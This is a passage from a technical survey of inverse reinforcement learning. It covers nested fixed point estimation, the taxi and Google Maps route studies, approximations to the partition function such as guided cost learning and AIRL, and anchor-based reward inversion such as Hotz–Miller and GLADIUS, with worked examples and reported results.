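Both passes must run again after every change to θ. One sweep over the states can take as many operations as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Large problems therefore need either special structure, as in a road network, or sampling, which the next section covers.

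### Rust's nested fixed point method

Rust's method for the bus data has the same structure. It is called nested fixed point because an inner loop solves the planning problem at every step of the outer search over θ. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) prove that the method has the same objective and gradient as maximum causal entropy IRL when rewards are linear and expectations are taken over the demonstrator's true behaviour. The two fields differ more in how they carry out the loops than in the objective.

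Econometricians usually solve the inner problem by soft policy iteration, which is Newton's method under another name. Write the soft Bellman equation as V = Γ(V). Because the derivative of a log-sum-exp is a choice probability, the derivative of Γ at V is γP, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the softmax policy for V. Newton's method for V − Γ(V) = 0 therefore moves to

V_new = V − (I − γP)⁻¹ (V − Γ(V))

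If u is that policy's expected reward plus entropy in each state, then Γ(V) = u + γPV, and the formula reduces to V_new = (I − γP)⁻¹u. V_new is the value of following the softmax policy forever, the same value that policy iteration computes.

Newton's method converges faster than repeated passes through the soft Bellman equation for the traveller who can go home for 0 or walk round the block in either direction for −1. At γ = 0.9 the soft value is 1.080. Starting from 0, three Newton steps give 0.892, 1.073 and 1.080, while three passes reach only 0.917. However, each Newton step solves a linear system, so a step takes about eight times as much computation when the number of states doubles.

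The gradient adds to the cost. The textbook approach solves another linear system for every weight, to find how V responds to it. Oğuz and Bray replace all of them with a single system,

λ = w + γPᵀλ

where w collects the effect of each state's value on the likelihood. This has the form of a forward pass, since Pᵀ moves weight from each state to its successors. The machine learning algorithm has a similar economy built in, because one set of expected visits serves every feature.

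### Removing the inner loop

We can avoid solving for V at every θ by treating the values as extra unknowns and the soft Bellman equations as constraints that need to hold only at the end. Su and Judd proposed this in 2012 and reported that it was much faster than a nested method, which solves for V at every θ. According to Rawat and Rust, it was faster only because the nested method used slow, plain passes through the Bellman equations, and the two approaches take roughly the same time when the nested method uses Newton's method instead.

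Another way is to estimate the policy first, from how often people took each action in each state. Under a fixed policy, V is linear in the rewards. If the rewards are also linear in θ, a program can solve a few linear systems once and then evaluate any θ quickly. If the reward is a neural network, the program must solve a new system whenever the network changes. A later section develops the linear case.

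Oğuz and Bray get round this by giving up the likelihood. If a₀ is some reference action, the softmax rule implies

log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀)

for every state and action. They put estimated probabilities on the left and the model's values on the right, form random weighted sums of the discrepancies, and choose θ to make the sum of their squares as small as possible. They need only slightly more sums than there are parameters. In each sum, V appears only through one weighted total, w · V, which equals λ · u for a λ that solves the equation above. This λ depends on the dynamics and the estimated policy but not on θ, so the program solves for each λ once, before the search begins. With a second round that uses better weights than random ones, the estimates are as precise in large samples as maximum likelihood.

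The test used a simulated grocery store that decides each day how much of a product to order. The store had 540 possible states, a neural network with 85 to 93 parameters represented the cost of holding stock, and the data were about 1.07 million simulated decisions. From a single starting guess, the first-round method was 435 to 7,575 times faster than nested fixed point, depending on the network and the search algorithm. A neural network needs many starting guesses because most searches end at a poor solution. With 21 starting guesses, the first-round method was 861 to 13,234 times faster.

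In a version with 5,400 states, using one of the search algorithms, solving for the λs took 872 seconds and each search took another 20 seconds on average. The nested method averaged 433,586 seconds per search, or about five days. That average is an underestimate, because Oğuz and Bray stopped any run that reached a week, including 62 per cent of the nested runs on the larger problem.

The faster methods were nearly as accurate. In the smaller problem, the best new estimate explained 97.3 per cent of the variation in holding costs, compared with 98.2 per cent for the best nested one. But the simulation supplied about 2,000 observations per state, and any method that begins with estimated choice probabilities needs plentiful data, because an action that nobody in the data took in a given state has infinite raw log-odds there.

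### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

The 2008 taxi study was the largest application of IRL at the time, as far as Ziebart and colleagues knew. They described each route by 22 features, which counted its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by direction. They learned one set of weights for all drivers from about 1,850 trips, a fifth of the usable ones, and tested it on the rest.

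The 78.8 per cent overlap given earlier is an average share of distance, not the share of routes that the model got right. A stricter measure is the share of trips for which at least 90 per cent of the distance matched:

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over hard values, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
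| Softmax over hard values, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Softmax over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for weights under which the driver's route scores higher than every alternative by a margin. Choosing the fastest route, which requires no learning, already matched 72.4 per cent. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects how often taxi drivers take the fastest route, and the partition function over routes improved on the best competing method by about one percentage point.

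### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied the same ideas to a road network with 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and held out another 10 million. Nearly all of the reward's 360 million parameters were corrections for individual road segments. The rest belonged to a neural network that scored segments by travel time, distance, surface and similar properties. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate model for each, which took 1.4 GPU-years in total.

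The reported gains in route quality of 16 to 24 per cent are relative increases in the share of predicted routes that exactly match the route the traveller took. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8 per cent under a hand-tuned mix of travel time and penalties to 49.6 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, it rose from 44.8 to 55.6 per cent, but this was measured in only nine metropolitan areas because there were no global data.

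Their algorithm first uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast method for finding the best path, to compute the hard value of every state. It then applies the soft Bellman equation H times, starting from those values. The modelled traveller follows the softmax policy for H steps and the single best path after that. At H = 0 the model is purely deterministic planning, at H = 1 it is the softmax rule over hard values, and as H grows it approaches the full soft model.

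Of the values of H tested, 10 gave the most accurate model, which also trained 70 per cent faster than the full model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh all nearby options and only approximate what lies beyond. A finite H also avoids infinite partition functions, which made the loss jump suddenly during training of the full model when rewards came close to zero.

Soft values contributed less to the gains than the detailed reward did. In the nine areas, deterministic planning with a simple linear reward matched 42.4 per cent of driving routes, and the hybrid algorithm matched 45.5 per cent. When the reward instead had a correction for every segment, the two methods matched 48.5 and 49.3 per cent. The hybrid's lead over the next-best IRL method was 0.23 percentage points for driving and 0.18 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call both differences statistically significant,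 but the p-values are 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some of the corrections don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error. This is useful for recommending routes. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of the matches may be due to drivers following the app's earlier advice.

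## Estimating the partition function when it cannot be summed

The backward pass that computes soft values has to visit every state. That is feasible for a road network, even one with 200 million states, but not for a robot arm with seven joints. The arm's state includes a position and a speed for each joint, which makes 14 numbers, and a grid with only ten values for each number would have 10¹⁴ points. The arm's actions are also continuous, so its partition function is an integral over every way it could move. Without a model of the dynamics, one can't write that integral down.

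Fitting a reward still requires log Z, or at least its gradient, which is the model's expected feature totals. Between 2012 and 2018, researchers developed several substitutes, and the recent methods below build on them. The temperature is 1 throughout this section. Unless stated otherwise, the dynamics are deterministic and rewards are undiscounted.

### A Gaussian around the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, use only the shape of the reward near the demonstration. Let u be the list of all d action values in a demonstration and r(u) its total reward. Let g be the gradient of r at u, and H the matrix of second derivatives. For a nearby list ũ,

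r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + (ũ − u)ᵀg + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u)

The exponential of the right-hand side is a Gaussian curve, and its integral has a known formula. This is the Laplace approximation:

log Z ≈ r(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g − ½ log|−H| + (d/2) log 2π

The log-likelihood of the demonstration, r(u) − log Z, is then

½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

The first term favours rewards with a peak close to the demonstration, and the second favours steep peaks. Suppose a single action u has reward −ku²/2, where the steepness k is unknown. The most likely value of k is 4 if the demonstration is at u = 0.5, and 100 if it is at u = 0.1, closer to the peak.

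The approximation is exact for quadratic rewards and otherwise works best when the reward has a sharp peak. Suppose a boat can steer in any direction, and its reward is κ times the cosine of its angle from the best bearing. At κ = 10, expanding around the best bearing gives log Z = 9.768, close to the true 9.781. At κ = 1 the peak is broad, and the approximation gives 1.919 instead of 2.074. If the demonstrated bearing is more than 90 degrees from the best one, the reward curves upwards there and the formula is undefined. Levine and Koltun avoid this by adding an artificial feature that turns every demonstration into a peak, then gradually reducing its weight to zero.

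The approximation also ignores any other peaks. If a second way of acting is just as good and far from the first, the approximation underestimates log Z by log 2 ≈ 0.693. Levine and Koltun see an advantage in ignoring distant alternatives, because their method can learn from a driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route, without having to account for the choice of route. For the same reason, it can't learn why the driver preferred that route to a distant alternative.

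Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, extended the method to two people in traffic who have different rewards and can't see each other's next move. When the researchers dropped the common assumption that the two people communicate instantly, the inferred rewards changed significantly.

### Averaging over sampled paths

Importance sampling estimates Z from M paths drawn from a distribution q that can produce any path:

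Ẑ = (1/M) Σⱼ exp(R(ξⱼ))/q(ξⱼ)

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some paths more often than others, so Ẑ equals Z on average. But the likelihood contains log Z, and log Ẑ is too low on average because the logarithm is concave.

In the two-state example, the three paths have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and Z = 6.437. If q is uniform, a single draw gives Ẑ = 3e with probability 2/3 and Ẑ = 3 with probability 1/3. The mean of Ẑ is 6.437, equal to Z, but the mean of log Ẑ is log 3 + 2/3 = 1.765, below the true log Z of 1.862. When Ẑ is the average of ten draws, the mean of log Ẑ rises to 1.855.

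The sampled gradient has a similar bias. It replaces the model's expected feature totals with an average over the sampled paths, weighted by exp(R)/q. If only one path is sampled, it gets all the weight whatever its reward, so with a uniform draw the estimated number of prizes per run averages 0.667 for any prize size θ. An observer who sees demonstrations averaging 0.8 prizes would therefore keep raising θ forever.

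The estimate becomes less reliable when q rarely produces a good path. Suppose q stops at once with probability 0.01, continues to the high reward with probability 0.66, and continues to the low one with probability 0.33. In nine out of ten batches of ten draws, no draw stops at once, and Ẑ is about 3.8. In most of the remaining batches, one draw does, and Ẑ is about 31. The long-run average of Ẑ is still 6.437, but hardly any batch gives an estimate close to that.

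In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) found that the estimated likelihood often grew without limit when they used small batches, because training can raise the reward of demonstrations that aren't in the sample without raising Ẑ. To prevent this, they added the demonstrations to the sample, which also limits the weights. If half the sample comes from demonstrations that follow the softmax model, the sampling density of any path is at least half of exp(R)/Z, so no weight can exceed 2Z. In the example above, the weight of stopping falls from 272 to 12.6. However, this method requires knowing how probable each demonstration was, which they could only approximate by fitting a Gaussian to the demonstrations.

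When outcomes are random, the transition probabilities appear in both the numerator and q, and cancel, so one can sample from a real machine without knowing its dynamics. But the average converges to the partition function of the trajectory model, which treats random outcomes as if the agent partly chose them. For the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a fair gamble on 2 or 0, the estimate of log Z approaches 1.933 as samples are added, while the causal soft value is 1.693.

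### Training a policy to estimate log Z

The best choice of q is proportional to exp(R), because every weight then equals Z and one draw is enough. This q is the softmax policy for the reward in question, so a good estimate of Z requires a good policy. For any policy,

expected reward + entropy = log Z − (divergence of q from the softmax distribution)

This is the identity for a single choice, applied to whole paths. The divergence is never negative, so the left-hand side is a lower bound on log Z, called a variational bound. Improving the policy tightens the bound. For the uniform draw, the bound is 0.667 + 1.099 = 1.765. This matches the earlier number because the logarithm of a single weight is R − log q, and its average is expected reward plus entropy.

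With random outcomes or discounting, the corresponding total of rewards and entropy bonuses is a lower bound on V(s₀), so this estimate, unlike importance sampling, suits the causal model.

The bound stays loose if the policy can't match the shape of the target policy. Dai and Du point out that a Gaussian policy, a common choice for continuous actions, can't represent several separate actions that are all nearly optimal. With two equally good and widely separated peaks, the best Gaussian covers one of them, and the bound is too low by about log 2, the same error the Laplace approximation makes. Dai and Du also describe diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action over a fixed number of steps and can represent many peaks. Training them usually requires samples from the target policy, which aren't available yet, so newer methods weight the training loss by exponentiated action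 values instead.

Guided cost learning trains a policy and a reward together. In each round, it runs the current policy and adds the resulting paths to the sample. It then adjusts the reward, a neural network, to make the demonstrations more likely, using the importance-sampled Ẑ to estimate their likelihood. Finally, it improves the policy a little for the new reward, with an entropy bonus, instead of solving the whole planning problem again.

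Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed robot, with 25 to 30 human demonstrations of each task. They compared it with relative entropy IRL, an earlier method that samples paths from a fixed distribution.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Policy from guided cost learning | New policy trained on the finished reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate in a rack | 0% | 100% | 100% |
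| Pouring almonds into a cup | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

When Finn and colleagues wrote a reward by hand for the plate task, the robot cracked a plate, so they did need a learned one. But the last column shows that the learned almond reward often failed when they used it to train a new policy for a new cup position, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to know what the demonstrator values. They conclude that such rewards explain the demonstrations only locally, and suggest that for hard tasks one can keep the policy and discard the reward.

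### A classifier in place of the sum

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one program, the generator, produces artificial samples, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. The generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator classifies as real. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) proves that guided cost learning is a special kind of GAN, in which the policy is the generator and the discriminator contains the reward.

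Suppose half the paths are demonstrations and half come from a policy with known path probabilities q(ξ). If the demonstrations follow the softmax model, the probability that a path is a demonstration is

D(ξ) = (exp(R(ξ))/Z) / (exp(R(ξ))/Z + q(ξ))

and the log-odds are R(ξ) − log Z − log q(ξ). So log Z enters as a constant in an ordinary classification problem, and the discriminator can learn it from labelled examples. In the two-state example, stopping makes up 0.422 of the demonstrations and 0.333 of the uniform samples, which gives log-odds of 0.237. Its reward is 1 and −log q is 1.099, so log Z must be 1 + 1.099 − 0.237 = 1.862.

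The best-fitting constant is an importance-sampling estimate with the demonstrations mixed into the sample, so the classifier still has sampling error. If the policy and the demonstrations both miss a good path, the fitted constant will be wrong too.

Classifying whole paths also worked badly in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the discriminator overfitted and gave the policy little useful guidance. They classified single actions instead:

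D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s))

Z has disappeared because f can be any function, and so can absorb the normalising term of each state. The policy's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, or f plus the usual entropy bonus. Training ideally ends when the policy matches the demonstrator's and the discriminator can do no better than D = ½. At that point exp(f) = π, so

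f(s,a) = log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The method has found the advantage without computing V. That is enough for imitation, but log π is a poor reward to reuse when the dynamics change. With log π as the reward, every state has a soft value of zero, because the exponentials of log π sum to one over the actions. Later consequences then make no difference, and the softmax policy is the old π whatever the dynamics are. Suppose that continuing from A now ends the process instead of leading to B. The chooser should then continue with probability 0.269 under the true reward, but under log π it still continues with probability 0.578.

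### Separating the reward from the soft value

To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

This method is adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). With deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form. The function g can therefore match the reward while the shaping term h matches the soft value. Fu and colleagues prove that the optimal g and h equal r and V, each up to a constant, if chains of linked states also join all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

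The result holds only if g does not take the action as an input. With deterministic dynamics, the state and action determine s′, so a function g(s,a) could absorb any part of the shaping term. A later section explains why the behaviour would not reveal this.

Random outcomes cause a different problem. The best f is still log π(a|s), which doesn't depend on what happens after the action, but γh(s′) does unless h is the same for every state the action can lead to. If a gamble leads either to a valuable state or to a worthless one, setting h equal to V makes f depend on which one occurs. Rawat and Rust describe the split as approximate in this case. They add that economic applications rarely meet either condition, since payoffs there usually depend on the action. Harold Zurcher's $8,000, for instance, is the price of an action, replacing an engine.

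### The disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer on a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run forwards. After inferring a reward from its behaviour, they shrank and disabled two of its front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The old gait no longer worked, so a reward that only encouraged the old actions would fail. In a second test, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved to block the demonstrated route.

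The scores reported in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) are averages over five runs, measured by the true reward:

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-path discriminator, reward may depend on action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Whole-path discriminator, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
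| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a discriminator with no special structure. By the end of training, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and contains no reward, so only the policy can be transferred. With the state-only reward from AIRL, the ant learned to turn round and crawl on its hind legs, while under the alternatives it didn't move forwards at all.

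The most informative comparison is between the two AIRL rows, which differ only in whether the reward could depend on the action. In the maze, the state-only reward did almost as well as the true reward. With the ant, it scored well under half as much, so it had captured the general aim of moving forwards but was a much poorer guide to a good gait.

Restricting the reward to depend only on the state can also hurt performance when nothing changes between training and testing. In an ordinary imitation test on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The expert scored 1,811.2.

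### Newer estimates, from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to use fewer samples or to avoid estimating log Z. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, replace random sampling with a solver that finds the best path for the current reward. They compute Z by summing over the demonstration and a few of these paths, or the demonstration and only the latest path in their simplest tests. With linear rewards, the method converged in 6 rounds on a task in which a point had to avoid one obstacle, and in 2 rounds each on tasks with four and five obstacles.

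A sum this short models a softmax choice among a few paths and doesn't estimate the full partition function. Mehrdad and colleagues warn that a path left out of the sum may be more probable than the demonstration. They therefore accept a new reward only if the solver's best path under it comes closer to the demonstration, in features or in cost. The test conditions favoured the method, since the demonstrations came from the same kind of solver with known reward weights.

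*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) replaces log Ẑ with an upper bound, the average logarithm of the weights plus a constant, because the logarithm of a sum over many samples makes it difficult to update the reward after each new demonstration. The constant depends on how widely the weights can vary. For uniform draws in the two-state example, the constant is 0.240 and the bound averages 2.006, against a true log Z of 1.862. If the largest possible weight is e¹⁰ times the smallest, the constant is 8.6.

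Constants don't affect the gradient, so training raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the sampled paths, giving every path equal weight. This update matches the exact gradient only if the sampled paths come from the softmax policy for the current reward, so any error in the policy carries over to the learned reward.

The method nevertheless did well on standard control tasks. Ghanem and colleagues ran each method 12 times and averaged its scores over the whole of training, on a scale where the expert scores 1:

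| Method | CartPole | MountainCar | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.92 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| AIRL | 0.95 | 0.23 | −0.54 | 0.71 |
| Recursive method | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

An average over training favours methods that learn fast, whether or not they end up with a better reward. Ghanem and colleagues also gave every method the same planning controller in place of the policies the older methods were designed for, so the table doesn't show how those methods perform at their best. On Hopper, another competing method scored 0.799, practically the same as the recursive method's 0.803.

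When we infer which of several goals someone is pursuing, each goal has its own partition function. Suppose one goal gives a reward of 1 only for stopping in A, while another gives a reward of 1 for every path. Stopping in A has the same reward under both goals, but log Z is 1.551 for the first and 2.099 for the second. If the goals were equally likely beforehand, seeing someone stop in A raises the probability of the first to 0.633, because stopping there is better than average for that goal. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) avoids estimating each log Z by training a model to infer the goal directly from the path.

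*rePIRL* (2026) applies the central idea of guided cost learning to language models that reason in steps. It trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's trajectories to approximate the partition function.

Even when Z is computed exactly, the ambiguity about shaping remains, so the learned reward may not transfer to new dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address this by collecting demonstrations under several dynamics. Their method first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a reliable estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations under whichever dynamics should reduce the remaining uncertainty. They prove a bound on the number of demonstrations needed for the reward to transfer to any dynamics, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of training dynamics. In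 their experiments, choosing the dynamics this way significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

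## Computing rewards directly from choice probabilities

The fitting methods so far search through candidate rewards, and each new candidate needs a new soft value function or a new estimate of the partition function. The softmax identity offers a shortcut. Rearranged for the reward, it is

r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V(s′)

An observer can estimate π from how often people take each action, and p from what happens next. The only remaining unknown is V, and if the observer can get it from the same data, they can compute each reward in one line of arithmetic.

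### Anchor actions

For two actions a and b in the same state, V(s) cancels and leaves the log-odds:

τ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller built an estimator on this equation in 1993, and economists call the equation the Hotz–Miller inversion. It gives the differences between action values but not the values themselves. A state with n actions has n unknown rewards but only n − 1 independent probabilities, because the probabilities add up to one. The observer therefore needs one more fact about each state.

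The usual choice is an anchor action a₀, whose reward the observer knows or fixes. An option to leave is a natural anchor. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues on readers of serialised fiction, in which giving up on a story has a reward of 0 and ends the process.

Writing the identity for the anchor and solving for V(s) gives

V(s) = r(s,a₀) − τ log π(a₀|s) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′)

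This equation is linear in V and contains no log-sum-exp. Writing it for every state gives a linear system with exactly one solution when γ is below 1. In matrix form, V = (I − γP₀)⁻¹(r₀ − τ log π₀), where P₀ holds the transition probabilities under the anchor. Since −τ log π(a₀|s) is the expected loss from committing to the anchor in advance, V(s) is the value of taking the anchor at every step plus the discounted sum of those losses. According to Kang and colleagues, Magnac and Thesmar formalised the result in 2002, and machine learning researchers rediscovered it in 2021.

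In the two-state example, suppose the observer has the four choice probabilities and knows that continuing from A and taking the low reward in B both pay 0. With these two actions as anchors,

V(B) = −log 0.269 = 1.313

V(A) = −log 0.578 + V(B) = 0.549 + 1.313 = 1.862

The other two actions end the process, so there is no later value to subtract:

r(A, stop) = log 0.422 + V(A) = −0.862 + 1.862 = 1

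r(B, high) = log 0.731 + V(B) = −0.313 + 1.313 = 1

The observer has recovered every reward without solving the chooser's planning problem. If the assumed anchor rewards are wrong, the other rewards are generally wrong too, although they still reproduce the choices.

### When the anchor is rare

The formula uses the logarithm of the anchor's probability, which is hard to measure for a rare action. If an action has probability p and the observer sees n independent choices, its observed frequency has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the approximate standard error of the log probability:

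√((1 − p)/(np))

For an anchor chosen in 10 of 1,000 observations, this is √(0.99/10), or about 0.31, compared with 0.03 for one chosen in 500 of 1,000. Reducing the rare anchor's error to 0.1 would take about 10,000 observations of that state. The estimated V(s) is also biased slightly upward because the logarithm is concave. With about ten anchor choices, the bias is roughly 0.05τ.

Estimation error for a rare action mainly affects that action's own inferred reward, unless the action is the anchor, in which case it affects every reward in that state and the rewards of actions that lead there. If the anchor leaves the process in the same state, the error recurs at every future step, which multiplies the error in V(s) by 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95 and τ = 1, an error of 0.31 in the anchor's log probability becomes an error of 6.3 in V(s). Most of this error cancels in the inferred reward for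 another action that stays in s, which is off by only 0.31, but the reward for an action that leads to a well-measured state is off by the full 6.3.

An anchor that ends or resets the process avoids this build-up. When Harold Zurcher replaces an engine, what follows doesn't depend on the old engine's mileage. If replacement costs the same at every mileage, then

V(s) = constant − τ log π(replace|s)

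Differences in value between mileages then follow from the replacement probabilities alone, without solving a linear system. However, Zurcher replaced no engine in the 1975 group before 121,300 miles, so at lower mileages the observed replacement frequency is zero and the formula gives an infinite value. Keeping the engine is far more common, but using it as the anchor would require knowing the running costs, which Rust wanted to infer.

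Researchers usually fit a smooth model of the choice probabilities, which uses data from similar states, and they sometimes impose a minimum probability. Both methods reduce some of the random error but add bias. If the true probability is 0.001 and the minimum is 0.01, V(s) is 2.3τ too low, even before errors accumulate.

### Hotz and Miller's two steps

Hotz and Miller's estimator reduces the damage from noisy probabilities by fitting a reward with only a few unknown weights, r(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a). The first step estimates the policy and the dynamics from the data. With that policy held fixed, every action value splits into two parts:

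Q(s,a) = θ · R(s,a) + E(s,a)

R(s,a) is the expected discounted total of the features after taking action a and then following the estimated policy. E(s,a) is the expected discounted total of the later entropy bonuses, or equivalently of the later hidden payoffs. Neither depends on θ, so a program computes them once, by solving one linear system for each feature and one for E. The second step puts this Q into the softmax rule and finds the θ that makes the observed choices most likely. This is an ordinary logit model, no harder to fit than a model of single choices.

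In the 100 runs used earlier to illustrate maximum likelihood, the chooser stopped 50 times, took the high reward 30 times and took the low reward 20 times. Stopping and taking the high reward each earn an unknown reward θ. In B, the chooser took the high reward with frequency 0.6, so continuing gives an average reward of 0.6θ plus an entropy bonus of 0.673. The log-odds of stopping are then θ − (0.6θ + 0.673), and the log-odds of taking the high reward in B are θ. The best fit to both is θ = 0.732, while full maximum likelihood gave 0.693.

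The gap arises because the first step treats the observed frequency of 0.6 as the true choice probability. To correct this, Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira proposed in 2002 to compute the softmax policy implied by the new θ, use it in place of the observed frequencies, and fit again. In the example, the next two estimates are 0.687 and 0.694, and the sequence settles at 0.693. Rawat and Rust explain that if the iteration converges, it reaches the same estimate as Rust's nested method, usually in less time.

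The iteration works well because the softmax policy maximises reward plus entropy, so a small error in the policy has almost no effect on the value. At θ = 0.693, the correct probability of the high reward in B is 0.667. Using 0.6 instead lowers the value of B by 0.010. Rawat and Rust report that this is why noise in the initial probabilities doesn't affect the precision of Aguirregabiria and Mira's estimate in large samples.

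Both methods still need an estimate of the dynamics, which is hard to get when the state has many variables. Adusumilli and Eckardt avoid estimating the dynamics by using regressions on the observed transitions to estimate R and E. According to Rawat and Rust, their approach is less precise than the older methods when the observer knows the mathematical form of the dynamics, but it can be more precise when the model of the dynamics has many parameters.

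### Learning one Q-function

A neural network can learn Q directly, without a list of features. Any Q determines a soft value function V_Q, a softmax policy and a reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) V_Q(s′)

Garg and colleagues used this in 2021 in inverse soft-Q learning, or IQ-Learn. It replaces the reward and policy networks of adversarial methods with a single network for Q. At τ = 1, one version maximises

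average of [r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) × (average V_Q at the start)

Here r is the reward computed from Q, and α sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. The first average is over the demonstrations, with later steps discounted.

Without the penalty, the objective is the average log probability of the demonstrated actions. Along discounted demonstrations, the average of V_Q(s) − γV_Q(s′) equals (1 − γ) times the average V_Q at the start. Substituting this into the objective leaves the average of Q(s,a) − V_Q(s), the log probability of each action. So the unpenalised method is behavioural cloning, which only fits the policy, and the data do not determine the level of Q. The penalty fixes the level by favouring small rewards, whether or not the true rewards are small. It also pulls the policy slightly away from the best fit.

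Kang and colleagues use the anchor to settle the level instead. Their method, GLADIUS, looks for the Q that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the average negative log probability of the observed actions. The second applies only when the person took the anchor, and is the squared Bellman error,

(r(s,a₀) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a₀) V_Q(s′) − Q(s,a₀))²

The true Q minimises both terms. But the second term uses only anchor choices, so a rarely chosen anchor is still a problem.

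Squaring causes the same bias here as in Nachum and colleagues' algorithm, because each observation contains only one next state. Suppose that the anchor leads with equal probability to a state with value 0 or a state with value 2, and γ = 0.95. Even with the true Q, replacing the expectation with the observed next state gives an average squared error of 0.90 instead of 0. Minimising this error would distort Q to make the two next states' values more similar. GLADIUS therefore trains a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V_Q(s′), and subtracts γ² times its squared prediction error. The estimated reward is Q − γζ, so the method never estimates the transition probabilities. With deterministic dynamics, it doesn't need the second network.

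Kang and colleagues prove that training reaches the best solution. The typical error in Q shrinks as N^(−1/2) with the number of observations N and, under suitable step sizes, as T^(−1/4) with the number of training steps T. The proof assumes that the network can represent the true Q and that small changes to its weights can change its output at each sampled point independently of the others. The second condition requires at least as many weights as sampled points.

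They tested GLADIUS on simulated versions of the bus problem, with mileage from 1 to 20, a running cost equal to the mileage, a replacement cost of 5 and γ = 0.95. Each simulated bus had a history of 100 decisions. The table gives the average percentage error in the inferred rewards:

| Bus histories | Rust's method, given the dynamics and the form of the reward | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Behavioural cloning |
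|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114.1 | 80.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113.0 | 72.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.12 | out of memory | 119.2 | 46.5 |

SAmQ is an earlier method that groups similar states. Surprisingly, GLADIUS did better than Rust's method, which had more information. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the score, which weights each mileage by how often it occurs. Of the decisions to keep an engine that they list for 1,000 histories, 71 per cent were at mileage 1, where GLADIUS was almost exact. At mileage 10, which never occurred, GLADIUS estimated the reward as −9.36 and Rust's method as −10.12, while the true reward was −10. GLADIUS therefore loses its advantage when predicting behaviour at unusual mileages.

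The large errors of IQ-Learn and behavioural cloning are also unsurprising, since neither objective includes the anchor's known reward. IQ-Learn did much better at imitation, the task Garg and colleagues designed it for. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, its policy matched the expert's average score after three demonstrations.

In a harder version, Kang and colleagues added up to 100 irrelevant variables to the state, each with about 20 possible values. With 1,000 bus histories, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.24 per cent with two such variables to 11.35 per cent with 100. This is a good result for a problem with about 10¹³⁰ states, but the convergence proof doesn't cover it, because almost every sampled state was different and a network with two hidden layers of ten units has far fewer weights than there were sampled points.

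### Classification followed by regression

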